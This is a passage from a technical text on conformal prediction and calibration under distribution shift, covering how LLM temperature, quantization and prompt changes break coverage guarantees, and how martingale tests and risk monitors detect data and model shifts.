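### Twelve settings on four benchmarks

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in three numerical formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit nf4) and at four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). In the main comparison, they ran every model in nf4 at temperature 0.5, using thresholds from each of the 12 combinations of format and temperature. The target was 90%.

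| Benchmark | Matching threshold | Average of 11 others | Worst of 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Chance can't explain the drop on MMLU-Pro, because each run had 2,500 calibration questions and 8,000 test questions. But the average depends on which settings were chosen. Nine of the 11 mismatched settings used a different temperature than in calibration, up to four times as high, and few companies would change it that much.

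Pooling calibration scores from all 12 settings gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. A pooled threshold guarantees only marginal coverage, and only if the mix of settings in use matches the mix in calibration.

### Why the direction varies

Lowering the temperature raises the top-ranked option's probability, which lowers its score. The effect on coverage therefore depends on where the model ranks the correct answers.

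If a model ranks the right answer first much less than 90% of the time, a threshold set for 90% coverage has to include right answers ranked lower, and a lower temperature tends to exclude them. If the model ranks the right answer first more than 90% of the time, the threshold falls among the scores of right answers ranked first, and a higher temperature can exclude those. Suppose such a model has a threshold of 0.35 and gives the right answer a probability of 0.70, with 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for the others. At temperature 2, the right answer's probability drops to 0.47, so its score (one minus the probability) rises from 0.30 to 0.53. That exceeds the threshold, as do the other answers' scores, so the set is empty.

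Doula and Mühlhäuser's results broadly fit this explanation, though they offer no theory of when coverage will rise or fall. On MMLU-Pro, sets built with the matching threshold contained about seven options, so the models often ranked the right answer low. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B's sets built with the matching threshold averaged 0.92 labels, so some were empty and few had a second label. At temperature 0.5, thresholds from other settings gave this model 94.6% coverage on average, above the target. But the reported averages imply that at each of the three higher temperatures, the worst threshold left practically every set empty.

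How much coverage drops also depends on the score. Temperature doesn't change the order of single-letter options, so a score based only on rank would keep its coverage. Adaptive prediction sets add up probabilities from the top of the ranking, and their average coverage on MMLU-Pro fell from 97.1% to 72.8% when the settings changed after calibration. With a version that also adds a small penalty for each place in the ranking, coverage fell less, from 95.5% to 87.6%, perhaps because of the penalty.

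### Temperature and quantization apart

In two further experiments, Doula and Mühlhäuser held one of the two deployment settings fixed and averaged over the other. When they kept the temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three formats, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 64.8%, so the failure is not limited to nf4. When they kept nf4 and averaged over the four temperatures, mismatched coverage was 84.2%, so the low temperature was the most damaging. These averages don't establish their conclusion that either setting alone can cause the failure, because the mismatched thresholds still came from settings that could differ from the deployment settings in both temperature and format.

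Other figures in the paper suggest that temperature caused most of the loss on MMLU-Pro. At temperature 0.5, average coverage rose by less than 2 points for seven of the eight models when every format used the largest of the 12 thresholds instead of its own. Coverage would have risen much more if the formats had needed very different thresholds.

Quantization mattered more for some models on DBPedia-14. For Qwen2.5-3B at temperature 0.5, average coverage with mismatched thresholds was 79.5% in nf4 and about 89% in the other two formats.

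A company that calculates the scores itself can avoid the temperature problem by scoring at a fixed temperature, whatever temperature it uses to generate text. A fixed scoring temperature can't undo quantization, because quantization changes the raw outputs.

### Hedging across settings

If the settings in use are unknown, the simplest repair is to list every setting that might be used, calibrate separately under each, and use the largest threshold. Raising a threshold never removes an answer from a set, so coverage is at least 90% under each listed setting, but there is no guarantee for any other. As with the enlarged sets for an unknown hospital, the sets can be larger than necessary even when nothing has changed.

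The alternative is to infer the setting from the model's output:

1. Calibrate a threshold for each setting at 95% instead of 90%.
2. For a new question, count how many options each of the 12 thresholds would admit.
3. Give these 12 counts to a classifier trained to recognise the setting, and use conformal prediction to form a set of plausible settings that contains the true one with probability 95%.
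4. Use the largest threshold among the plausible settings.

The prediction set can miss the right answer only if the plausible settings don't include the true one or the true setting's 95% threshold excludes the right answer. Each happens at most 5% of the time, so coverage is at least 90%. This coverage is an average over the mix of settings used in calibration, which is a weaker guarantee than 90% coverage under every setting.

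The averages for the eight models on MMLU-Pro in nf4 show the cost:

| Threshold | Coverage at temperature 0.5 | Options per set | Coverage over four temperatures | Options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 90% | 7.1 | 90% | 7.1 |
| Largest | 92% | 7.5 | 98% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 97% | 8.6 | 99% | 9.2 |

At temperature 0.5, the largest threshold seems to add few extra options only because that temperature needs nearly the largest threshold anyway. Over all four temperatures, both methods return almost all of the options, of which each question has about 9.5 on average. The two-stage method did better on DBPedia-14, where the setting was often easier to recognise. Averaged over the temperatures, its sets were smaller than those from the largest threshold for five of the eight models. For one of these five, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they had 3.0 labels instead of 6.0.

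### A new prompt template

Companies also change the instructions around a question. Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), using a model that answers only when it is confident enough. The *risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong, and they set a budget of 10%. They used four-option science questions to choose a confidence threshold that kept an upper confidence bound on the risk within the budget, then changed the prompt template.

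| Template for Qwen3-4B | Risk, old threshold | Answered, old threshold | Risk, recalibrated | Answered, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Formal wording did almost no harm, but the reasoning template raised the risk to twice the permitted level. Out of 100 questions, the model answered 67 with the old threshold and got about 14 wrong, compared with 36 answered and two or three wrong with the new threshold. The 31 questions that recalibration removed therefore had an error rate of about 36%.

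Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning prompts spreading probability more widely over the options. That explains why the model answered fewer questions, but it doesn't by itself explain why more of its answers were wrong. The results suggest the model made more errors at the same level of confidence. The test covered one model and one benchmark, so it doesn't show how often a new template does this much damage.

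### What recalibration costs

Recalibration needs a minimum number of labelled questions. If a model answers m questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which falls below 10% only when m reaches 29. With fewer labels, no threshold can meet the 10% risk budget, however good the model is.

Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to the science questions and measured how the number of new labels affected the share of questions it answered. The model answered none with 25 labels from the new benchmark, 28% with 50, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. Adding the old calibration data to the 500 new labels cut the share to 42%. The move changed the subject of the questions as well as the scores, but the minimum of 29 labels applies to any recalibration with this bound.

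A change of settings is cheaper to correct than a change of subject. The correct answers to old multiple-choice questions stay the same, so a company can rerun the questions under the new settings and calculate a new threshold without paying for labels. Recalibrating for written answers costs more because claim filtering needs labels for the new statements the model produces.

The new threshold may also make the model much less useful. Salem and colleagues calibrated three models separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and average risk never exceeded 7%, but Gemma-3-4B answered only 5.8% of questions at 4 bits, compared with 29.4% at 16 bits. They did not test a threshold from one precision at another, so the result supports recalibrating after quantization but doesn't show that the old threshold would be safe.

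### Unannounced changes

A company that uses a model through a provider's API may not know that anything has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, every hour for up to several months. They sent the letter "x", requested one token of output (a word or part of a word), and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 queries and flagged only unusually large jumps.

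Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody confirmed these changes. When they asked four providers about earlier ones, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs only the output text. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that repeated queries at temperature zero give different outputs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the output constant. Over 23 days, the test found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests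 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Both tests can raise an alarm after a single step of further training, which may have no effect on coverage. The input-shift detectors for the sales orders had the same limitation. After an alarm, the company can rerun its labelled calibration questions with the old threshold. Because the questions haven't changed, a drop in coverage can't come from a harder batch.

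Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If coverage were 50% on the affected requests and 90% on the rest, average coverage would be 83.6%, and a test on a small sample might miss the problem.

### Records that make recalibration possible

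To recalibrate, a company has to reproduce the conditions under which the model now runs. The provider needs to record the exact weights, the numerical format, the temperature, the full prompt template with any hidden system prompt, and the serving software and hardware. It doesn't have to publish all of this. It could return an identifier with every response and change the identifier whenever any of these items changes. The company could then keep a separate threshold for each configuration and use the matching one.

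The identifier has to describe the configuration used for each request, because a provider may send identical questions to differently configured servers. The customer needs its own record of the calibration questions, their correct answers and the formula for the score. It also needs access to a new configuration before the provider switches traffic to it. Otherwise, the first prediction sets under the new configuration will use a threshold from the old one.

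## Handwritten digits and tests that watch a data stream

The US Postal Service digit set contains 9,298 handwritten digits from postal codes, each a greyscale image of 16 × 16 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003), in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*, went through the digits in their original order and bet against exchangeability as each one arrived. The game is fair if the digits are exchangeable, so no betting scheme should then be expected to make a profit. One scheme multiplied its starting capital by more than 10¹⁸, which would happen with probability below 10⁻¹⁸ if the digits were exchangeable.

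*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports that a scheme of this kind, starting from 1, ended with 4.71 × 10¹⁸ on the digits in their original order and 0.0142 after shuffling. In the original order, the evidence built up early enough to be useful, and Vovk judges that it would have been right to retrain a classifier by about the 2,400th digit.

The order of the digits also affects predictions. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) reports that 95% prediction sets made more errors on the original order than on a shuffled one, especially among the last 2,007 digits, which form the standard test set. Barber and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Australian electricity data, though they compared coverage rather than betting against exchangeability.

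### From scores to p-values

Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, set out the first half of the method. When the nth digit arrives with its label:

1. Give each of the n digits so far a score. Here the score is the distance to the nearest image with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A high score means that the image looks more like some other digit.
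2. Count the scores that are higher than the new one. Add a random fraction θ of the scores equal to it, counting the new score itself.
3. Divide by n. The result is the *conformal p-value*, pₙ.

If the new digit has the fourth-highest of 100 scores, its p-value is between 0.03 and 0.04, so a small p-value indicates an unusual case. A 90% prediction set built from the same scores leaves out the true label when the p-value is 0.1 or less, but the p-value also shows how close the label came to being included.

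If the digits are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The proof works backward from the last digit. By the rank argument, pₙ is uniform even given the first n digits as an unordered collection. With the last digit removed, the remaining n−1 digits are still equally likely to have arrived in any order, so pₙ₋₁ is uniform whatever pₙ was. The same argument applies to each earlier p-value, back to the first.

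### Betting against uniformity

A player starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a bet before each p-value appears. Each bet is a nonnegative function f(p) that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When p appears, the player's capital is multiplied by f(p). If the p-values are independent and uniform, the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is called a *martingale*.

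One simple bet is f(p) = 0.5 · p^(−0.5), which wins on small p-values:

| p-value | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

With a starting value of 1, the p-values 0.04, 0.64 and 0.04 would give 2.5 × 0.625 × 2.5 = 3.9, and six p-values of 0.04 in a row would give 244.

*Ville's inequality* limits false alarms. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the player stops on reaching c, the expected capital is still at most 1. It is also at least c times the probability of reaching c, so that probability can't exceed 1/c. A user who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the stream runs and however often they look. Repeated ordinary tests lack this guarantee. Someone who runs a fresh 5% test on each month's data has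 a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### Capital lost while nothing changes

Under exchangeability, the expected capital stays at 1 only because a few runs reach very large values. In a typical run the capital shrinks. With the bet above, the natural logarithm of the capital falls by 0.19 per case on average, so after 100 exchangeable cases the capital is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

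Losing capital before the data change delays detection. Suppose that after the change the p-values follow exactly the density 0.5 · p^(−0.5) that the bet assumes. The capital then grows by about 36% per case. A player who still had 1 would reach 100 in about 15 cases, but the typical player has already lost capital and needs about 78. The schemes that Vovk used on the digits lose much less, because they mix many bets and do not have to bet in every round.

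Vovk also applies two older procedures to the problem. *CUSUM* raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier point, so earlier losses don't matter. *Shiryaev–Roberts* adds one new unit of capital before every bet and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. Under exchangeability, the total minus the number of units added is a fair game, so the expected wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality. With c = 20,000, a service that handles 20,000 cases a day could average one false alarm a day.

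### Two kinds of shift in the digits

The large final capital doesn't show what changed. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates the evidence into two tests. The first compares each digit only with earlier digits that have the same label, so a change in how often each digit occurs leaves its p-values uniform. It responds to changes in how a given digit looks, perhaps because of new handwriting or a new scanner. The second gives all images with the same label the same score, so it responds to changes in label frequencies.

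The label test ended above the original test's 10¹⁸, and Vovk concludes that label shift alone can explain the original finding. But the appearance test reached about 10¹⁰, with nearly all of the growth over the last 2,007 digits, and label shift can't produce that. Apparently both the label frequencies and the appearance of the digits changed. The change in appearance is worse for someone using prediction sets, because class-wise calibration corrects for new label frequencies but not for digits that look different.

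### Changes that leave no evidence

A finite sequence can provide evidence against exchangeability but can never establish it. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) give the example of a coin whose bias changes after the first toss and then stays fixed. The sequence is not exchangeable, but no test can reliably detect this because only one toss has the original bias. A test also cannot detect a change that happened before monitoring began if it has no earlier data, because the observations it receives are exchangeable with one another.

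With some scores, a test can miss a change of any size. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulates an input X and an outcome Y that both have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.5. The best prediction of Y is then X/2. The score is the true density of Y given X, which is ideal for prediction. After 10,000 cases, the means jump to 20 for X and 10 for Y. The points before and after the jump don't overlap, but the errors Y − X/2 have the same distribution as before, so the p-values stay uniform and a test that bets against uniformity can't detect the change.

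A jump to 2 for both means is much smaller, but it moves the average error from 0 to 1. In the simulation, it drove the capital above 10²⁵⁵. A fixed 90% interval would cover only about 69% of outcomes after the small jump, but still 90% after the large one. Missing the large jump is therefore harmless in this example if only coverage matters. Detecting a change in the inputs requires an additional score that depends on them, and each test needs a stricter alarm threshold when several run together.

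The choice of bet matters as much as the choice of score. Fedorova and colleagues tested 6,435 small satellite images in their original order. After 1,000 images, a mixture of bets on small p-values, like the one above, had turned a starting capital of 1 into 0.013. On the same p-values, an adaptive scheme, which estimates the density of past p-values and uses the estimate as its next bet, had reached 3.74 × 10¹⁵. The distribution of the p-values had a second peak, where bets on small p-values lose. A break in exchangeability doesn't always produce small p-values. If the noise in a series decreases over time, for example, new cases look unusually typical and their p-values cluster near 1. On the postal digits, the adaptive scheme ended with 3.9 × 10⁸, less than the mixture's 2.0 × 10¹⁰. Fedorova and colleagues attribute this to the adaptive scheme's flexibility.

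### When new cases become normal

Each new case joins the pool that later cases are compared with. After a change, the pool fills with cases from the new distribution, so the p-values drift back towards uniform and the capital starts to fall. A user who checks too late may find little evidence of the change.

Comparing every new case with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the p-values are then no longer independent. Nine reference scores divide the number line into ten gaps. Under exchangeability, the first new score is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands in the top gap, the second new score has a 2/11 chance of landing there too, because two of the 11 places it could take among the ten known scores are in that gap. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) bets against these changing probabilities instead of against uniformity,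 which keeps the limit on false alarms exact. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed but subtracts a penalty for not knowing the reference distribution exactly.

### Why the player can't bet on the raw data

It would seem simpler to skip the p-values and bet on the data themselves. Ramdas and colleagues prove that no such martingale can work, and coin tosses show why. Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by a on heads and by b on tails. Independent tosses are exchangeable whatever the coin's bias π, so the bet must be fair for every π:

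πa + (1 − π)b = 1.

This holds for every π only if a = b = 1, which means not betting at all. Allowing bets that lose on average doesn't help, since a and b must then both be at most 1.

Conformal p-values avoid this problem by limiting the information available to the player. Bets can depend only on the p-values, not on the data behind them, and the random fraction θ removes a little more information. If an engineer uses the raw data to choose a favourable moment to stop, the expected capital at that moment may exceed 1, but the probability of ever reaching c is still at most 1/c.

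Ramdas and colleagues construct a different test that can use the raw data. Their test computes a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence under a mixture of models in which each outcome depends on the previous one, and the denominator is its probability under the best-fitting single coin. This is like playing a separate game against every possible bias and counting only the lowest capital. The result, called an *e-process*, never exceeds the capital in the game against the true bias, so the same alarm threshold works even though the e-process is not a martingale. The test clearly rejected exchangeability on 4,404 days of rain records for north London.

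### Tests for harmful change only

A non-exchangeable series, such as rain that comes in spells, may need no action, because dependence alone often reduces the coverage of prediction intervals very little. Alarms over dependence can be especially troublesome for models that adapt as they run. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that forecast errors can already be dependent, and that overlapping forecasts and the model's own updates can strengthen this dependence in the scores a monitor uses.

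Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether the model has become worse by more than a tolerance the user sets. The loss can be any bounded one, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit:

1. From labelled data collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the old average loss.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since deployment. The bounds must hold at all times simultaneously, which betting arguments like the one above make possible.
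3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm over a tolerable change is at most 5%.

They tried this on prediction sets for small photographs, with a target coverage of 90% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They tested three strengths of artificial fog, and only the densest consistently raised an alarm. On handwritten digits, they monitored a classifier's error rate. Shifting the image within the frame increased the error rate most, although a person would have little trouble reading the shifted digits. How severe a change looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance, as the results from the two-sample detectors on the sales orders also suggested.

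Martingales on conformal p-values did not distinguish shifts that had a large effect on the error rate from shifts that had little. In one simulation the share of one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, with little effect on the error rate, and in another it rose from 50% to 85%, with a large effect. The martingales' capital behaved similarly in both.

An average taken since deployment is slow to reflect a later change. If the intervals miss 10% of the first 1,000 cases and 20% from then on, the average miss rate takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, though this causes occasional false alarms.

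### How many labels it takes to notice

The most direct check is to collect a batch of outcomes and count the misses. Suppose coverage has fallen from 90% to c. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, a one-sided test needs about

n = [ (1.645 · √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 · √(c(1−c))) / (0.9 − c) ]²

labelled outcomes.

| Coverage falls from 90% to | Labelled outcomes needed |
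|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

For a weekly forecast, 250 outcomes take almost five years to collect. The formula also assumes independent outcomes and a single test at a time fixed in advance. With the design effect of 3.7 from the example of benchmark questions in groups of ten, the requirement rises from 250 to about 930 outcomes. A test that the user can check at any time generally needs even more labels.

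*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries to reduce the number of true labels needed by supplementing them with predicted ones. Another way to need fewer labels is to use the p-values instead of just hits and misses, which discard most of the information in the scores.

### Adapting to some shifts and raising an alarm for others

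*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with the likelihood-ratio weights used for the election counties. Its motivating example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, no alarm is needed, because the training data include many similar patients. But the hospital does need an alarm if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

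WATCH runs two betting games at once. The first uses only the inputs, and when its capital passes a threshold, the system starts to estimate how the mix of inputs has changed. The second uses labelled outcomes. To compute its p-values, the system initially weights all past cases equally, but once the estimation starts, it weights each case by its estimated likelihood ratio. If the ratios are right and the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, the weighted p-values remain uniform and the second game's capital should not grow. If the capital grows large anyway, the system raises an alarm, which it attributes to an extreme covariate shift if the inputs have also changed and to concept shift if they haven't. If a new microbe caused the alarm but the patients had also become older, WATCH would therefore wrongly attribute it to covariate shift.

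On data from a US survey of medical spending, the researchers created a mild shift that did not push coverage below 90%. An ordinary martingale raised alarms anyway, while the weighted one did not and also gave narrower intervals. They then measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift, compared with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests applied to misses:

| Data | Weighted betting, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Tracking misses, same limit | Weighted betting with restarts | Tracking misses with restarts |
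|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The betting method was three to five times as fast as the other method under the strict limit on false alarms. When both methods could restart, with an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, betting was slightly faster on the first dataset and no faster on the second.

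Podkopaev and Ramdas had found the opposite. In their simulation, most martingales failed to detect a shift that lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Those martingales had only 100 cases from before the shift and used a simple mixture of bets, whereas WATCH started with a separate calibration set and a more adaptable betting scheme. These differences may explain much of the disagreement, but the shifts also differed.

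Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory. Earlier versions stated that the weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are right, but there is a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new case not depend on the order of earlier ones, given their values. Many time series don't meet this condition, but covariate shift with independent cases does, so the experiments are still valid.

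### Tests in current software

MAPIE, an open-source Python library for conformal prediction, now includes all three kinds of check: tests on a finished dataset, betting tests on a stream and monitoring for a harmful rise in error. MAPIE's guide, *Exchangeability Testing*, warns users not to shuffle the data first, because the tests examine its order. It also says labels may arrive late or for only some cases, as long as the labelled batches are representative. If a company labels only the cases that customers complain about, an alarm may result from that selection rather than from a shift.

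Another package, nonconform, implements bets of the form used in the worked example. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the package and sets the alarm threshold at a capital of 1,000, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.1%. The user decides whether to retrain or recalibrate.
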